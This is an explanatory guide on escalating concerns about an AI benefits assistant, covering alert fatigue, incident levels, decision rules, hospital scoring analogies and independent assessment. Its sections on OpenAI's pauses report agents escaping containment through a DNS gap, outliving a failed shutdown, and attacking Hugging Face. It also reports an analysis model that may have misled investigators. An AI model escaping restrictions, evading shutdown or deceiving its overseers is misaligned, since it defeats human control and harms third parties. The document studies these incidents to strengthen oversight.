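People pay less attention to alarms when they get too many. Google's *How to alert on SLOs* explains that no settings can catch every problem instantly without sending staff too many alerts, most of which need no action. *Site Reliability Engineering* sets a limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift because handling one properly, including follow-up, takes about six hours.

The best evidence comes from medicine. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians who received automatic reminders during patient visits. With each additional reminder in a visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Acceptance also fell when reminders were repeated for the same patient. The study was observational, so patients with complicated illnesses may explain some of the effect. A 2006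 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Overriding an irrelevant alert is the right decision, so these figures don't show how many important warnings clinicians missed.

The number of alerts can also rise suddenly. In the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, daily alerts from Epic's sepsis model rose by 43% across 24 US hospitals, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

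The manager should remove any alarm that doesn't lead to a definite action, and combine alarms that have the same cause. She should also record how many alarms led staff to a real problem. If ten in a row revealed no real problem, she needs to change the threshold before clerks start ignoring the alarms.

### A four-level table

The table below applies these rules to an AI system. The proposed deadlines are untested, so an organisation should try them on two or three past incidents before adopting them.

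| Level | What staff see | Whom to tell | By when | Restrict use meanwhile? | Outside assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Serious harm that has happened or is about to, or actions that nobody can stop | The head of the organisation, the vendor, and emergency services if lives are at risk | Within an hour | Yes, switch the system off unless that would do more harm | Yes, request it within two working days |
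| 2 | A near miss, an action outside the system's permissions, a false or hidden record, or a confirmed rise in serious errors | The manager, the vendor and the independent panel | The same working day | Yes, switch off the affected function or have a person check all its decisions | Yes, request it within five working days, for this fault only if that is enough |
| 3 | An unexplained change, such as a high monthly count or a new gap between groups | The manager and the vendor | Within two working days | Partly: no new uses, permissions or optional updates | Only if nobody can explain it within ten working days, when it moves to Level 2 |
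| 4 | An ordinary error that staff can correct | The manager, in a monthly summary | The end of the month | No | No |

If the county found nine errors in the monthly re-check, the incident would start at Level 3. It would move to Level 2 if the county found 13 more in the extra re-check of 400 claims. Twelve errors in the first 200 claims would put the incident at Level 2 immediately, and the county would suspend the assistant as it had agreed to do. If a wrong refusal had already caused a family to lose its home, the incident would be at Level 1 regardless of the number of errors.

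### How the legal deadlines compare

Laws on advanced AI also set deadlines, but for developers' reports to governments. Delaney and colleagues give California's two deadlines and the EU Code's range of 2 to 15 days, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives New York's. The laws and the Code cover audits or outside evaluation separately from these reports.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
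| California SB 53 | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| California SB 53 | Other critical safety incidents | 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
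| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The one-hour deadline for Level 1 is much shorter than any of these because its purpose is to stop the harm. A regulator needs a reasonably accurate account, which takes longer to prepare. OpenAI has also set deadlines for telling the public about misbehaviour by its models. According to Fried and Sabin, it allows six business days for a case that is ready to disclose and 12 for one that needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, which often involve other organisations, can take longer.

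None of these deadlines guarantees that the county will hear anything. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers events such as a loss of control that injures someone, so a run of wrongly refused benefits would not qualify. The reports also go to authorities, not to customers. The manager therefore has to rely on the notice period in her contract to learn of a serious fault.

A deadline that starts at discovery also does nothing to speed up discovery. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian Medicare statistics website in June 2026, but the authorities heard about it only in September. The county should record when a fault began as well as when someone noticed it. A long gap between the two dates means its checks are too infrequent or cover the wrong things.

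### OpenAI's pause in September 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company responds when its monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. The system alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can prove within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are expected to do this even if they don't know what caused the alarm. OpenAI announced this rule in August, after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

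On 20 September, an OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions again. It was training on a search task and was supposed to use a stored copy of the web. But it found a gap in the controls on DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numerical ones, and used it to send questions to a public chatbot. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the agent kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

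OpenAI stopped that training run first. It later paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools. The company, quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), said it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming.

By 25 September, when it published its report, OpenAI knew how the agent had got out but not whether its fix worked or whether there were other gaps, so it paused work in which nobody had found a fault. It had good reason to distrust its own repairs, because this was the first escape it had acknowledged since it tightened security in August (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). Its safety argument had also assumed that the model could not reach the live internet. Once that proved false, any other run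 that relied on the same controls was in doubt.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, the pause lasted until 1 October. On 24 October, The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported the restart. OpenAI now has a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order. The company also decided to start a fresh run instead of continuing to train the model that had escaped. During the pause, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document their safety reasoning before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

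Outsiders cannot tell whether the pause prevented another escape. OpenAI also set the conditions for restarting and judged for itself whether it had met them. But the failed shutdown is a clear warning to other organisations, because the agent ran for hours even though the alert and the human response were both fast. The county should practise switching off its assistant at least once a year, including on a day when the vendor's usual contact is away.

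### Restrict first or assess first

A pause delays an AI company's work and costs it money, but switching off a benefits assistant can hurt claimants. With the assistant off, the county's clerk would have time to decide only 600 claims a month, and 1,400 people would have to wait.

Leaving the assistant on during the assessment also does harm. If its error rate has doubled, it gets 40 more claims seriously wrong every month, or 120 more over a three-month assessment.

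A partial restriction is often better than either. If the assistant recommends refusing 20% of claims, the clerk could read all 400 refusals properly in 100 hours. That would leave 50 of the clerk's 150 hours for the 1,600 approvals, or just under two minutes each. The clerk would miss some wrong approvals, and the county might later ask those families to repay money. But few people would wrongly lose their benefits, and nobody would wait months for a decision.

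The manager should restrict use before the assessment if the harm is hard to reverse or still spreading, or if a restriction would cause little disruption. Under the EU Code, developers must similarly act when a risk is unacceptable or may soon become so, for instance by restricting use or withdrawing the model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In April 2020, the University of Michigan's hospital switched off its sepsis model because the pandemic had changed its mix of patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. The hospital did not need a full evaluation first, since staff could still look for sepsis as they had before it had the model.

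It makes more sense to assess the system before switching it off when staff can easily correct its errors, or when the alternative is worse. For example, a hospital that switched off its tool for checking drug interactions might put patients in more danger than the tool's faults did. Even then, the assessment needs an interim deadline, such as a first opinion within ten working days, so that the manager can reconsider whether to keep the system running.

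Staff should save the evidence before restricting anything, as they would for any strange output. The manager should write down the conditions for resuming normal use on the same day. Otherwise the clerk may go back to approving refusals unread as soon as the office gets busy. Once the conditions are met, the manager can restore one type of claim at a time, much as OpenAI reviewed its research workloads individually after the July incident.

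## Weigh several signals against the cost of an assessment

Some events justify an outside assessment by themselves, such as a payment that the assistant stopped without permission. More often, the county manager will have several smaller worries at once: an evasive letter from the vendor, a new model version, and a slightly high error count. She has to decide whether they justify the expense together.

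### The decision rule

An assessment is worth requesting when:

probability of a serious fault × loss the assessment would avert > cost of the assessment

The cost of an assessment includes the assessors' fee, staff time and delay. In an example with invented figures, a $40,000 fee, $10,000 in staff time and $10,000 from postponing a useful update for three months add up to $60,000.

The averted loss is smaller than the total harm a fault could do. Suppose a serious fault would cost claimants and the county $1.5 million before anyone noticed it by other means. If assessors find such faults 75% of the time, and the county can then prevent 80% of the loss, assessing a system with this fault averts $900,000 on average (1.5 million × 0.75 × 0.8). The manager should count claimants' losses as well as the county's.

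The break-even probability is 60,000 ÷ 900,000, or 6.7%. She should call in assessors if she thinks a serious fault is more likely than that. An assessment can therefore be worthwhile even if she is fairly confident that the assistant is sound.

### What one signal adds

Suppose the base rate is 3%, so 30 of 1,000 comparable systems have a serious fault and 970 do not. A cluster of complaints appears at 60% of the faulty systems and 10% of the sound ones. That makes 18 faulty systems and 97 sound ones with complaints, so a system with complaints has an 18 in 115 chance of being faulty, or about 16%. An assessment would avert an average of $141,000 in losses, more than twice its cost, so the manager should call for one.

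If complaints also cluster at 40% of sound systems, 388 sound systems have them. The probability is then 18 in 406, or about 4%, and the average averted loss is $40,000, which is too little for one such signal to justify an assessment.

Several signals are easier to combine using odds. A 3% probability is odds of 3 to 97, or 0.031. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the share of faulty systems that show it divided by the share of sound systems that do. For the weaker signal, the ratio is 60 ÷ 40, or 1.5. Two independent signals of this strength raise the probability to 6.5%, just short of the 6.7% threshold, and three raise it to 9.5%, which is enough to justify an assessment. With two signals, the gap is far smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs, so a cheaper check makes more sense than a firm yes or no.

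She also has to count signals she looked for and did not find. The absence of the weaker signal multiplies the odds by 40 ÷ 60, which cancels out the presence of another signal of the same strength. If she checks three such signals and finds two, the probability is 4.4%, the same as for one signal alone. A manager who checks ten signals and reports only the ones present will make almost any system look suspicious.

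### When signals share a cause

Multiplying the ratios assumes that one signal does not make another more likely, either among sound systems or among faulty ones. Suppose the county introduces a confusing new claim form. Claimants complain, and clerks overrule the assistant more often because they read the form differently. The manager sees two signals, but the form could have caused both even if the assistant is sound.

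To allow for this, she should ask how much the second signal adds once she knows about the first. If 80% of faulty systems with complaints also have frequent overrides, and so do 70% of sound systems with complaints, the second ratio is 80 ÷ 70, or 1.14. The probability then rises from 4.4% to 5.0%, not to 6.5%. If the two signals always appear together, the second adds no information.

A serious fault can cause complaints, overrides and a high error count together. The manager can still count these as separate signals, because such a fault is what she is looking for. Counting them separately can mislead her when they share a cause unrelated to a fault, such as a new form, a newspaper story or one unhappy clerk who both files the complaints and does the re-checks. Before adding two signals together, she should try to find an explanation other than a fault that would account for both.

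### When nobody knows the base rate

No one has measured how many claim-sorting assistants have serious faults, so she should try several base rates and see whether the decision changes. The table gives the probability of a fault after each result, using the same invented signals.

| Base rate | One strong signal (60% against 10%) | One weak signal (60% against 40%) | Three independent weak signals |
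|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% | 1.5% | 3.3% |
| 3% | 16% | 4.4% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 40% | 14% | 27% |

At a base rate of 10%, an assessment is worth its cost even without a signal, but at 1%, even the strong signal is not quite enough to justify one. Between those rates, the decision depends on the signals. The manager does not need an exact base rate, only a view on whether it is above 1.2% if the strong signal has appeared, or above 4.5% if only one weak signal has.

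Serious problems can be much more common than people expect. In TEMPER, most hospitals had them, whether or not triggers had flagged the hospital. Where faults are that common, an overseer should spend less effort on signals and more on assessing every system.

The likelihood ratios are guesses too, since nobody has counted how often sound AI systems attract complaints. The rule is still useful because it requires the manager to write down her guesses so the independent panel can question them.

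### How hospitals score patients

Hospital staff have long had to combine weak signals. A ward nurse is not an intensive care specialist but has to decide when to call one. In the UK, nurses use the National Early Warning Score 2 (NEWS2) to help with this decision.

Under the Royal College of Physicians' *The NEWS scoring system* (2017), a nurse gives 0 to 3 points each for breathing rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature, with more points for readings further from normal. A patient who needs extra oxygen gets another 2 points.

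Suppose a patient is alert, breathing ordinary air with normal blood pressure, and has these readings:

| Sign | Reading | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 22 a minute | 2 |
| Blood oxygen | 95% | 1 |
| Pulse | 105 a minute | 1 |
| Temperature | 38.5°C | 1 |

None of these would alarm anyone on its own, but together they score 5. The Royal College of Physicians' *NEWS thresholds and triggers* (2017) sets 5 as the key threshold for an urgent response by clinicians who can assess acutely ill patients. At 7 or more, the responding team must include staff with critical care skills.

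A total can also hide one very bad reading. A patient who is suddenly confused but otherwise normal scores only 3. NEWS2 therefore has a second trigger, a score of 3 on any single sign. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *Clinical response to the NEWS trigger thresholds* (2017), the nurse then checks the patient at least hourly and tells the patient's own medical team, who decide whether to escalate.

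The score's points have a firmer basis than the responses they trigger. Researchers derived the score's predecessor from 198,755 sets of vital signs and checked it against deaths within 24 hours. The rules about whom to call came from expert opinion.

### Whether calling a team helps

Even a score that predicts deterioration well won't save patients if staff don't call the emergency team or the team can't help. *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system* (Hillman, Chen, Cretikos and colleagues, 2005) reports the largest early test, a trial called MERIT in 23 Australian hospitals. Twelve hospitals, chosen at random, introduced an emergency team that staff could call when a patient met set criteria, while the other 11 carried on as before.

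Over six months, cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned admissions to intensive care together came to 5.3 per 1,000 admissions in hospitals with the new teams and 5.9 in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the criteria and later went to intensive care.

Reviewers disagree about what went wrong. *Do medical emergency teams improve the outcomes*, an appraisal of the trial, points to the missed calls and suggests that the trial may also have been too small. *Evaluating processes of care and outcomes of children in hospital (EPOCH)*, the protocol for a later trial, attributes the problem to the criteria, because fewer than half of the patients urgently admitted to intensive care had met them. It adds that staff referred about 90% of the patients who met the criteria to intensive care teams, with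 or without the new system. The 30% and the 90% are probably compatible, because a doctor can telephone intensive care without making a formal emergency call. If so, the earlier trial compared a new way of getting help with informal ways that already worked fairly well.

Preparation may matter too. Staff in the MERIT hospitals had four months to prepare and made 8.7 calls per 1,000 admissions. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* describes a hospital that prepared for 12 months and had 48.7 calls per 1,000 surgical patients. Long-term deaths also fell there, but the study compared a single hospital with its own past.

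Later evidence is more favourable but weaker in design. *Rapid response systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015) combined 29 studies and found 13% lower hospital mortality among adults and 35% fewer cardiac arrests. Only five of the studies had a control group or another design that could account for existing trends. The rest compared hospitals before and after introducing the team, so the measured effect would also include any other improvement in care. The EPOCH trial, which tested a score for children in 21 hospitals, found in 2018 that the score had not reduced deaths, although fewer children reached intensive care late.

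Hospitals kept or added medical emergency teams without waiting for better proof. *Introduction of Medical Emergency Teams in Australia and New Zealand* reports that all 12 MERIT hospitals with a team still had one in 2007, and that five of the other 11 had added one by 2005.

The most useful finding for the county is that hospital staff often failed to call even when they had clear criteria and a team on hand. A manager who has to spend $60,000 and admit to a problem will be more reluctant. The office should record every time its score reaches the threshold, whether or not anyone calls for an assessment, and send that record to the independent panel.

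### Martha's Rule

A score can also miss a patient whose family can see that something is wrong. Martha Mills, 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after her family repeatedly raised concerns. Under Martha's Rule, which English hospitals began to introduce in 2024, patients, families and staff can request a rapid review by a different team if they think a patient is getting worse and nobody is responding.

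Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports more than 19,000 calls between September 2024 and July 2026, with a record 1,678 in July. NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives a breakdown of the first 13,481:

| Who called | Calls | Share about acute deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Families and carers | 9,682 | 29% |
| Patients | 1,862 | 20% |
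| Staff | 1,937 | 60% |

Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 13% led to a transfer, for example to intensive care, and 45% to another change in treatment. Most of the remaining calls concerned poor communication or other clinical worries, such as delayed tests.

Between June 2025 and March 2026, staff recorded an early warning score before 2,255 of the deterioration calls. In 81% of these cases the score would not have triggered escalation, yet 69% of those patients then had a transfer or a change in treatment. Families clearly notice some things that the score leaves out. However, the score does not necessarily miss 81% of deteriorating patients, because nobody needs to call when it triggers escalation. The figures also don't show how many lives the calls saved, since some patients would have received the same treatment anyway.

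Publicity brings in other kinds of calls. In Patient Safety Learning's *Martha's Rule* (2026), an anonymous nurse describes a hospital that had run a similar service for six years. The service used to get five to ten calls a month, mostly from people worried about a patient, but now gets more complaints about things like waiting times. The nurse wants to keep the service and give people other ways to make those complaints.

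Seven hospital trusts tested the rule in their emergency departments and handled the 69 calls they received in about six months without extra clinical staff. The NHS plans to extend the rule to all emergency departments by March 2028.

A county could copy the rule by printing a telephone number on every refusal letter. Claimants would call it to ask for a person to review the decision, and the independent panel would see a monthly list of the calls. Most calls would not reveal a serious fault, so a clerk should sort them first. But the panel would learn of some families who never file an appeal.

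### A draft score for AI systems

The score below is structured like NEWS2. It covers four kinds of signal: what the system is used for, how much the vendor discloses, how the system's abilities have changed, and what its outputs look like.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Errors are trivial | Errors cost people time or money, but staff can put them right | Errors can do lasting harm, but a person properly checks the decisions that could cause it | Errors can do lasting harm, and nobody properly checks many of those decisions |
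| Opacity | The vendor answers all six requests with specifics | Some answers are evasive | The vendor refuses one request | The vendor refuses again after an offer of confidentiality, forbids testing, or admits that nobody has tested such cases |
| Capability | No change since the last assessment, or since launch | A new version with no new abilities | A new ability, which staff have switched off or check by hand | A new ability in use that nobody has assessed |
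| Outputs | The usual error count | One odd output that staff could not reproduce | A high count or a gap between groups, not yet explained | A confirmed rise, or any event that calls for action after one case |

The office would respond as follows:

- **Total of 4 or less, with no 3:** carry on with the monthly checks.
- **Total of 5 or 6:** take a cheaper step first, and finish it within ten working days.
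- **Total of 7 or more:** request an outside assessment.
- **A 3 for opacity, capability or outputs:** request an assessment whatever the total, unless the panel gives written reasons not to.
- **A 3 for context:** work through the decision rule once, and again if the use changes.

Context needs its own rule because it stays the same from month to month, and would otherwise set off the trigger every time.

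Here is how the county's assistant might score over a few months.

| When | Context | Opacity | Capability | Outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January: the clerk cannot check most recommendations, and the vendor's answers are partly evasive | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| February: the clerk starts to read every refusal properly | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| March: a new version arrives, and the re-check finds nine errors | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
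| A week later: the vendor refuses to explain how it counts errors | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 7 |

In January, context scores 3, so the manager applies the decision rule. At a 3% base rate of serious faults, an assessment averts an average of $27,000 in losses, so it is worth its $60,000 cost only if she thinks the rate is more than twice that. In the meantime, she can reduce the risk by changing how the clerk spends the day, which lowers the context score to 2.

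In March, the total is 6, so she does the extra re-check of 400 claims and writes to the vendor. Suppose the re-check finds 11 errors, more than the usual eight but fewer than the 13 that would trigger an assessment alone, and the vendor refuses for the first time. A first refusal would not be enough alone either, but the errors, the refusal and the new version together bring the total to 7, so she requests an assessment.

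The score has weaknesses. It adds points, while the decision rule multiplies a probability by a loss. Adding can imitate multiplying if each point stands for roughly the same factor, such as a doubling, but nobody has measured what factor a point represents. If each point is a doubling, three points represent only an eightfold difference, and losing a home is far more than eight times as bad as getting the wrong library hours, so an office should not use the score for a system with a context score of 0. The score may also count one cause twice, for instance when a harmless change in a new version makes clerks mark more decisions as errors.

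### How to test the score

Nobody has validated this score, or any other score of this kind, for AI systems. The thresholds of 5 and 7 come from NEWS2, where they apply to a different scale, so they are only a starting point.

A first study would check whether high-scoring systems have more faults. Researchers would score a large number of systems in use, then send assessors to 100 high scorers and 100 low scorers without telling them which was which. If the assessors found serious faults in 16 of the high scorers and 3 of the low scorers, the difference would probably not be due to chance. At $60,000 each, the 200 assessments would cost $12 million, so a government or a foundation would probably have to pay.

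A second study would check whether using the score prevents harm. MERIT is a good template. *Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* describes its three phases: two months of measurement, four months of training and six months with the teams in operation. Researchers could randomly assign whole offices to use the score or keep using their own judgment, then compare how many claimants suffered serious harm per 1,000 decisions. The number of assessments would be a poor measure of success because any score can increase it.

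The same people should look for harm in both groups, without knowing which offices use the score. The trial would also need to provide longer training than MERIT did and count how often an office reached the threshold but did not call for an assessment.

### Scarce assessors and cheaper steps

Even a well-tested score would help little if no assessor were available. Brundage and colleagues list quickly adding auditors without lowering quality among the most urgent challenges for frontier AI. Demand for audits is also likely to grow. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.

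Weak triggers make the shortage of assessors worse. If every office with the weaker signal in the example called for help, 406 of 1,000 would call, and only 18 of those would have a serious fault. With the stronger signal, 115 would call, including the same 18 with serious faults. A queue also reduces the loss each assessment can avert. If the loss builds up evenly over a year and assessors arrive six months late, an assessment averts half as much, and the break-even probability doubles to 13.3%. When more offices call than assessors can visit, assessors should start where they expect to avert the largest loss per week of work.

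A cheaper step can often settle the matter. The manager's options include:

- re-checking more claims
- comparing the old and new versions on the same claims
- asking other offices that use the product whether they have seen the same thing
- paying an independent expert for two days to read the vendor's documents and the county's records
- commissioning an assessment of one new ability or one fault

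Suppose a two-day review costs $4,000, and the expert conducting it raises concerns about 70% of faulty systems and 10% of sound ones. The manager has seen one weak signal, so the probability of a fault is 4.4%, and a full assessment would lose about $20,000 on average. If the expert raises concerns, the probability rises to about 25% and she should request the assessment. If the expert raises none, it falls to 1.5% and she can wait. Starting with the review gains about $16,000 on average, after subtracting its cost. This works only if the expert looks at new evidence and does not just read the complaints that first worried the manager.

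Offices that use the same product can also share an assessment. If six counties split the $60,000, each pays $10,000, and the break-even probability falls from 6.7% to 1.1%, provided the assessors test each county's kind of claims. At a 3% base rate, the shared assessment is worth its cost even before any county has seen a signal.

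## Request the assessment and agree its terms

The county's score reached 7 in March, so the manager has to write to assessors. They can answer only the question she asks, using the evidence the vendor lets them see. A vague request or weak terms can therefore waste the whole fee.

### State the question and the decision

The manager should base her question to the assessor on what worries her. After the vendor released a new version of the assistant, the re-checks found 20 serious errors in 600 claims, when 12 would be normal. She should therefore ask whether the new version gets more claims seriously wrong than the old one and, if so, which claims and why. "Is the assistant safe?" is too vague, because an assessor could test almost anything and answer yes.

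The decision is whether to go back to the old version. She should write down which findings would lead her to go back and which would lead her to keep the new version. If she would keep the new version whatever the assessors found, she should not pay for the assessment.

She also has to say how big a difference would matter, since that determines the size of the test. Suppose the error rate has risen from 2% to 3.3%. If assessors run 150 past claims through both versions, they can expect about three errors from the old version and five from the new, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,500 claims, they can expect about 30 and 50. If the versions share 15 of those errors, 35 claims go wrong only with the new version and 15 only with the old. Chance alone would produce a split this uneven less than 1% of the time.

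The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, lists three things an outside assessment can do: confirm a claim, add an independent method, or supply missing expertise. The manager should ask for a new test that uses the county's definition of an error, because repeating the vendor's test might only confirm the vendor's figure.

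### Choose the kind of assessor

This kind of work is often called *assurance*. According to *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, some firms that sell it specialise in technical testing, while others bring in experts from the field where the AI is used, such as doctors or hiring managers. The county needs both, because someone has to run the two versions and someone has to know when a refusal breaks the benefit rules.

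| Assessor | Questions it suits | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist AI evaluator | Does the new version make more errors? Does it obey instructions hidden in a letter? | May not know the benefit rules |
| Auditor | Does the office follow its own checking procedure? Do the vendor's records support its figures? | May read documents without testing the system |
| University group | Does the assistant treat some groups worse than others? | May work slowly and will want to publish |
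| Regulator | Does the system break the law? | Chooses its own cases |
| Security firm | Could an outsider steal claimants' data? | May overlook wrong decisions that involve no attack |

For the March question, a specialist evaluator working with a retired benefits officer would be a good choice. The manager should ask candidates for a report from a similar job, the names of the people who would do the work, and any published standard they follow. They might follow the best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), a network of AI institutes from nine countries and the EU.

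### What OpenAI agreed to after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of isolation and attacked another company, Hugging Face. The investigation by METR and Redwood Research shows how much the terms of an assessment affect what outsiders can find out. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the investigation's terms in unusual detail.

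Three investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. The original plan was two days, but they pointed out gaps in the data in their drafts, and OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them more data. They began with about 285 transcripts, the records of what individual agents did, and ended with about 1,300.

OpenAI set the period to be investigated, 26 June to 13 July, and almost everything the investigators read was from 7 July or later. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what instructions they had and whether they hid their actions. OpenAI had requested the seventh question, whether the nature of the test contributed to the behaviour. The agreement did not cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work.

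METR took no payment, though it used roughly $400,000 of free credits for OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR could describe the terms in general and say whether anything important was missing. It stated that, apart from redactions marked in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The investigators could not query the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The transcripts were far too long to read in six days, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had run the other 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators caught it making mistakes and describing the attackers too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied to them.

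METR still thought the exercise set "an excellent precedent", and thanked OpenAI for bringing outsiders in early and sharing unredacted transcripts. Critics thought the team was too small and the scope too narrow. Some argued that nobody should call a report independent if the company can cut material from it and decide whether to invite its authors again. Charnock and colleagues listed the limits on access and staffing, but counted the investigation as evidence that such work is feasible and valuable.

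METR had published its own idea of a full investigation in July, so we can compare the two. The left-hand column comes from The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

| What METR says a full investigation needs | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | No access to the main model |
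| Complete transcripts, or the environments to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Nothing, since the origins of the behaviour were out of scope |
| Weeks or months | Six days on site |

METR also suggests experiments that remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes. It accepts that a narrower first investigation can give the public basic facts sooner, as this one did.

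The narrow scope probably did more damage than the redactions. The investigators got more data from OpenAI when they asked, but they could not examine why the agents behaved as they did or whether the fixes would hold. Another OpenAI agent escaped its restrictions 25 days after the report came out. It used a different gap, so a wider investigation might not have prevented the escape. The county should still let its assessors add questions and request more data later, because they can't know at the start what will be missing.

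### Check independence

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It covers evaluators who work inside AI companies and sets five conditions:

- Companies should not own or govern their evaluators, give them significant other business, or make payment depend on the findings. Evaluators keep full editorial control.
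- Companies should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak freely to the company's board. Companies may redact only for a limited time and to protect things like trade secrets, privacy and security.
- Companies should not retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators need funding that will survive such findings.
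- Evaluators should get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

The Hugging Face investigation fell well short of the last condition. METR met the payment condition, if free credits don't count as a reward.

The signatories point to a longer document, AEF-1, as an example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's conflict-of-interest rules are full of loopholes. The rules cover whether evaluators work for the company or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not a job they left last month or one they hope to get. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosures about its autumn assessment of Anthropic, where the answer to the employment question was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.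 Scientific journals' questions typically cover the past few years, and those at *PNAS* cover the past 48 months.

Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 does not forbid a company's competitor from controlling its assessor. Anthropic, for example, invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. He acknowledges that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, and that there is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He also thinks the standard does too little about friends and relatives, donors with stakes in AI companies, and evaluators' hopes of future access.

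Bak-Coleman had criticised the Forum's industry ties in an earlier post. People involved in the project responded by pointing him to AEF-1, which he then criticised in detail. The Forum had already conceded in its letter that its list was incomplete and that "far more work will be necessary".

An assessor's hope of future access is the hardest of these problems to solve with a disclosure form. METR admits in a footnote that it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its substantive conclusions. The admission is to METR's credit, but it also confirms that even a group that takes no payment faces this pressure.

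The county can avoid some of this by paying the assessors itself and choosing them without the vendor's approval. It should ask each candidate:

- In the past four years, has anyone on your team, or a close relative, worked for, owned shares in or discussed a job with the vendor, the developer or a competitor?
- Who are your largest funders, and do they have stakes in any of those companies?
- Do you sell other services to the vendor, or hope to?

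A "yes" need not rule a candidate out, because assessors are often useful for their industry experience. Bak-Coleman describes how two American heart associations let an expert with ties to a competing company join the discussion but not vote on the affected recommendations. Similarly, an assessor who used to work for the vendor could explain how the software works and leave the conclusions to colleagues.

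### Match the access to the question

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative". The Code doesn't define these phrases in practical terms. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) propose three access levels of their own, which they believe match the phrases.

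At the lowest level, AL1, evaluators have "black-box" access, so they can question the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. AL2 adds "grey-box" access to some internal measurements, such as log-probabilities, which show how likely the model considered each possible next word. If the assistant would refuse a borderline claim 60% of the time, a black-box tester may have to submit the claim dozens of times to measure that rate, while a tester with log-probabilities can often estimate it from one attempt. AL3 gives "white-box" access to everything inside the model, and evaluators can also retrain it to see what it could do.

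| Level | Information about the model | When Charnock and colleagues think it might suit | A county question it could help answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low risk | Does the new version get more of our claims seriously wrong? |
| AL2, grey-box | Substantial | A release with a significant jump in capability | How close was the assistant to the opposite decision, and what did the vendor change? |
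| AL3, white-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capability, or a release that depends on the result | Does the model have dangerous abilities that ordinary tests fail to bring out? |

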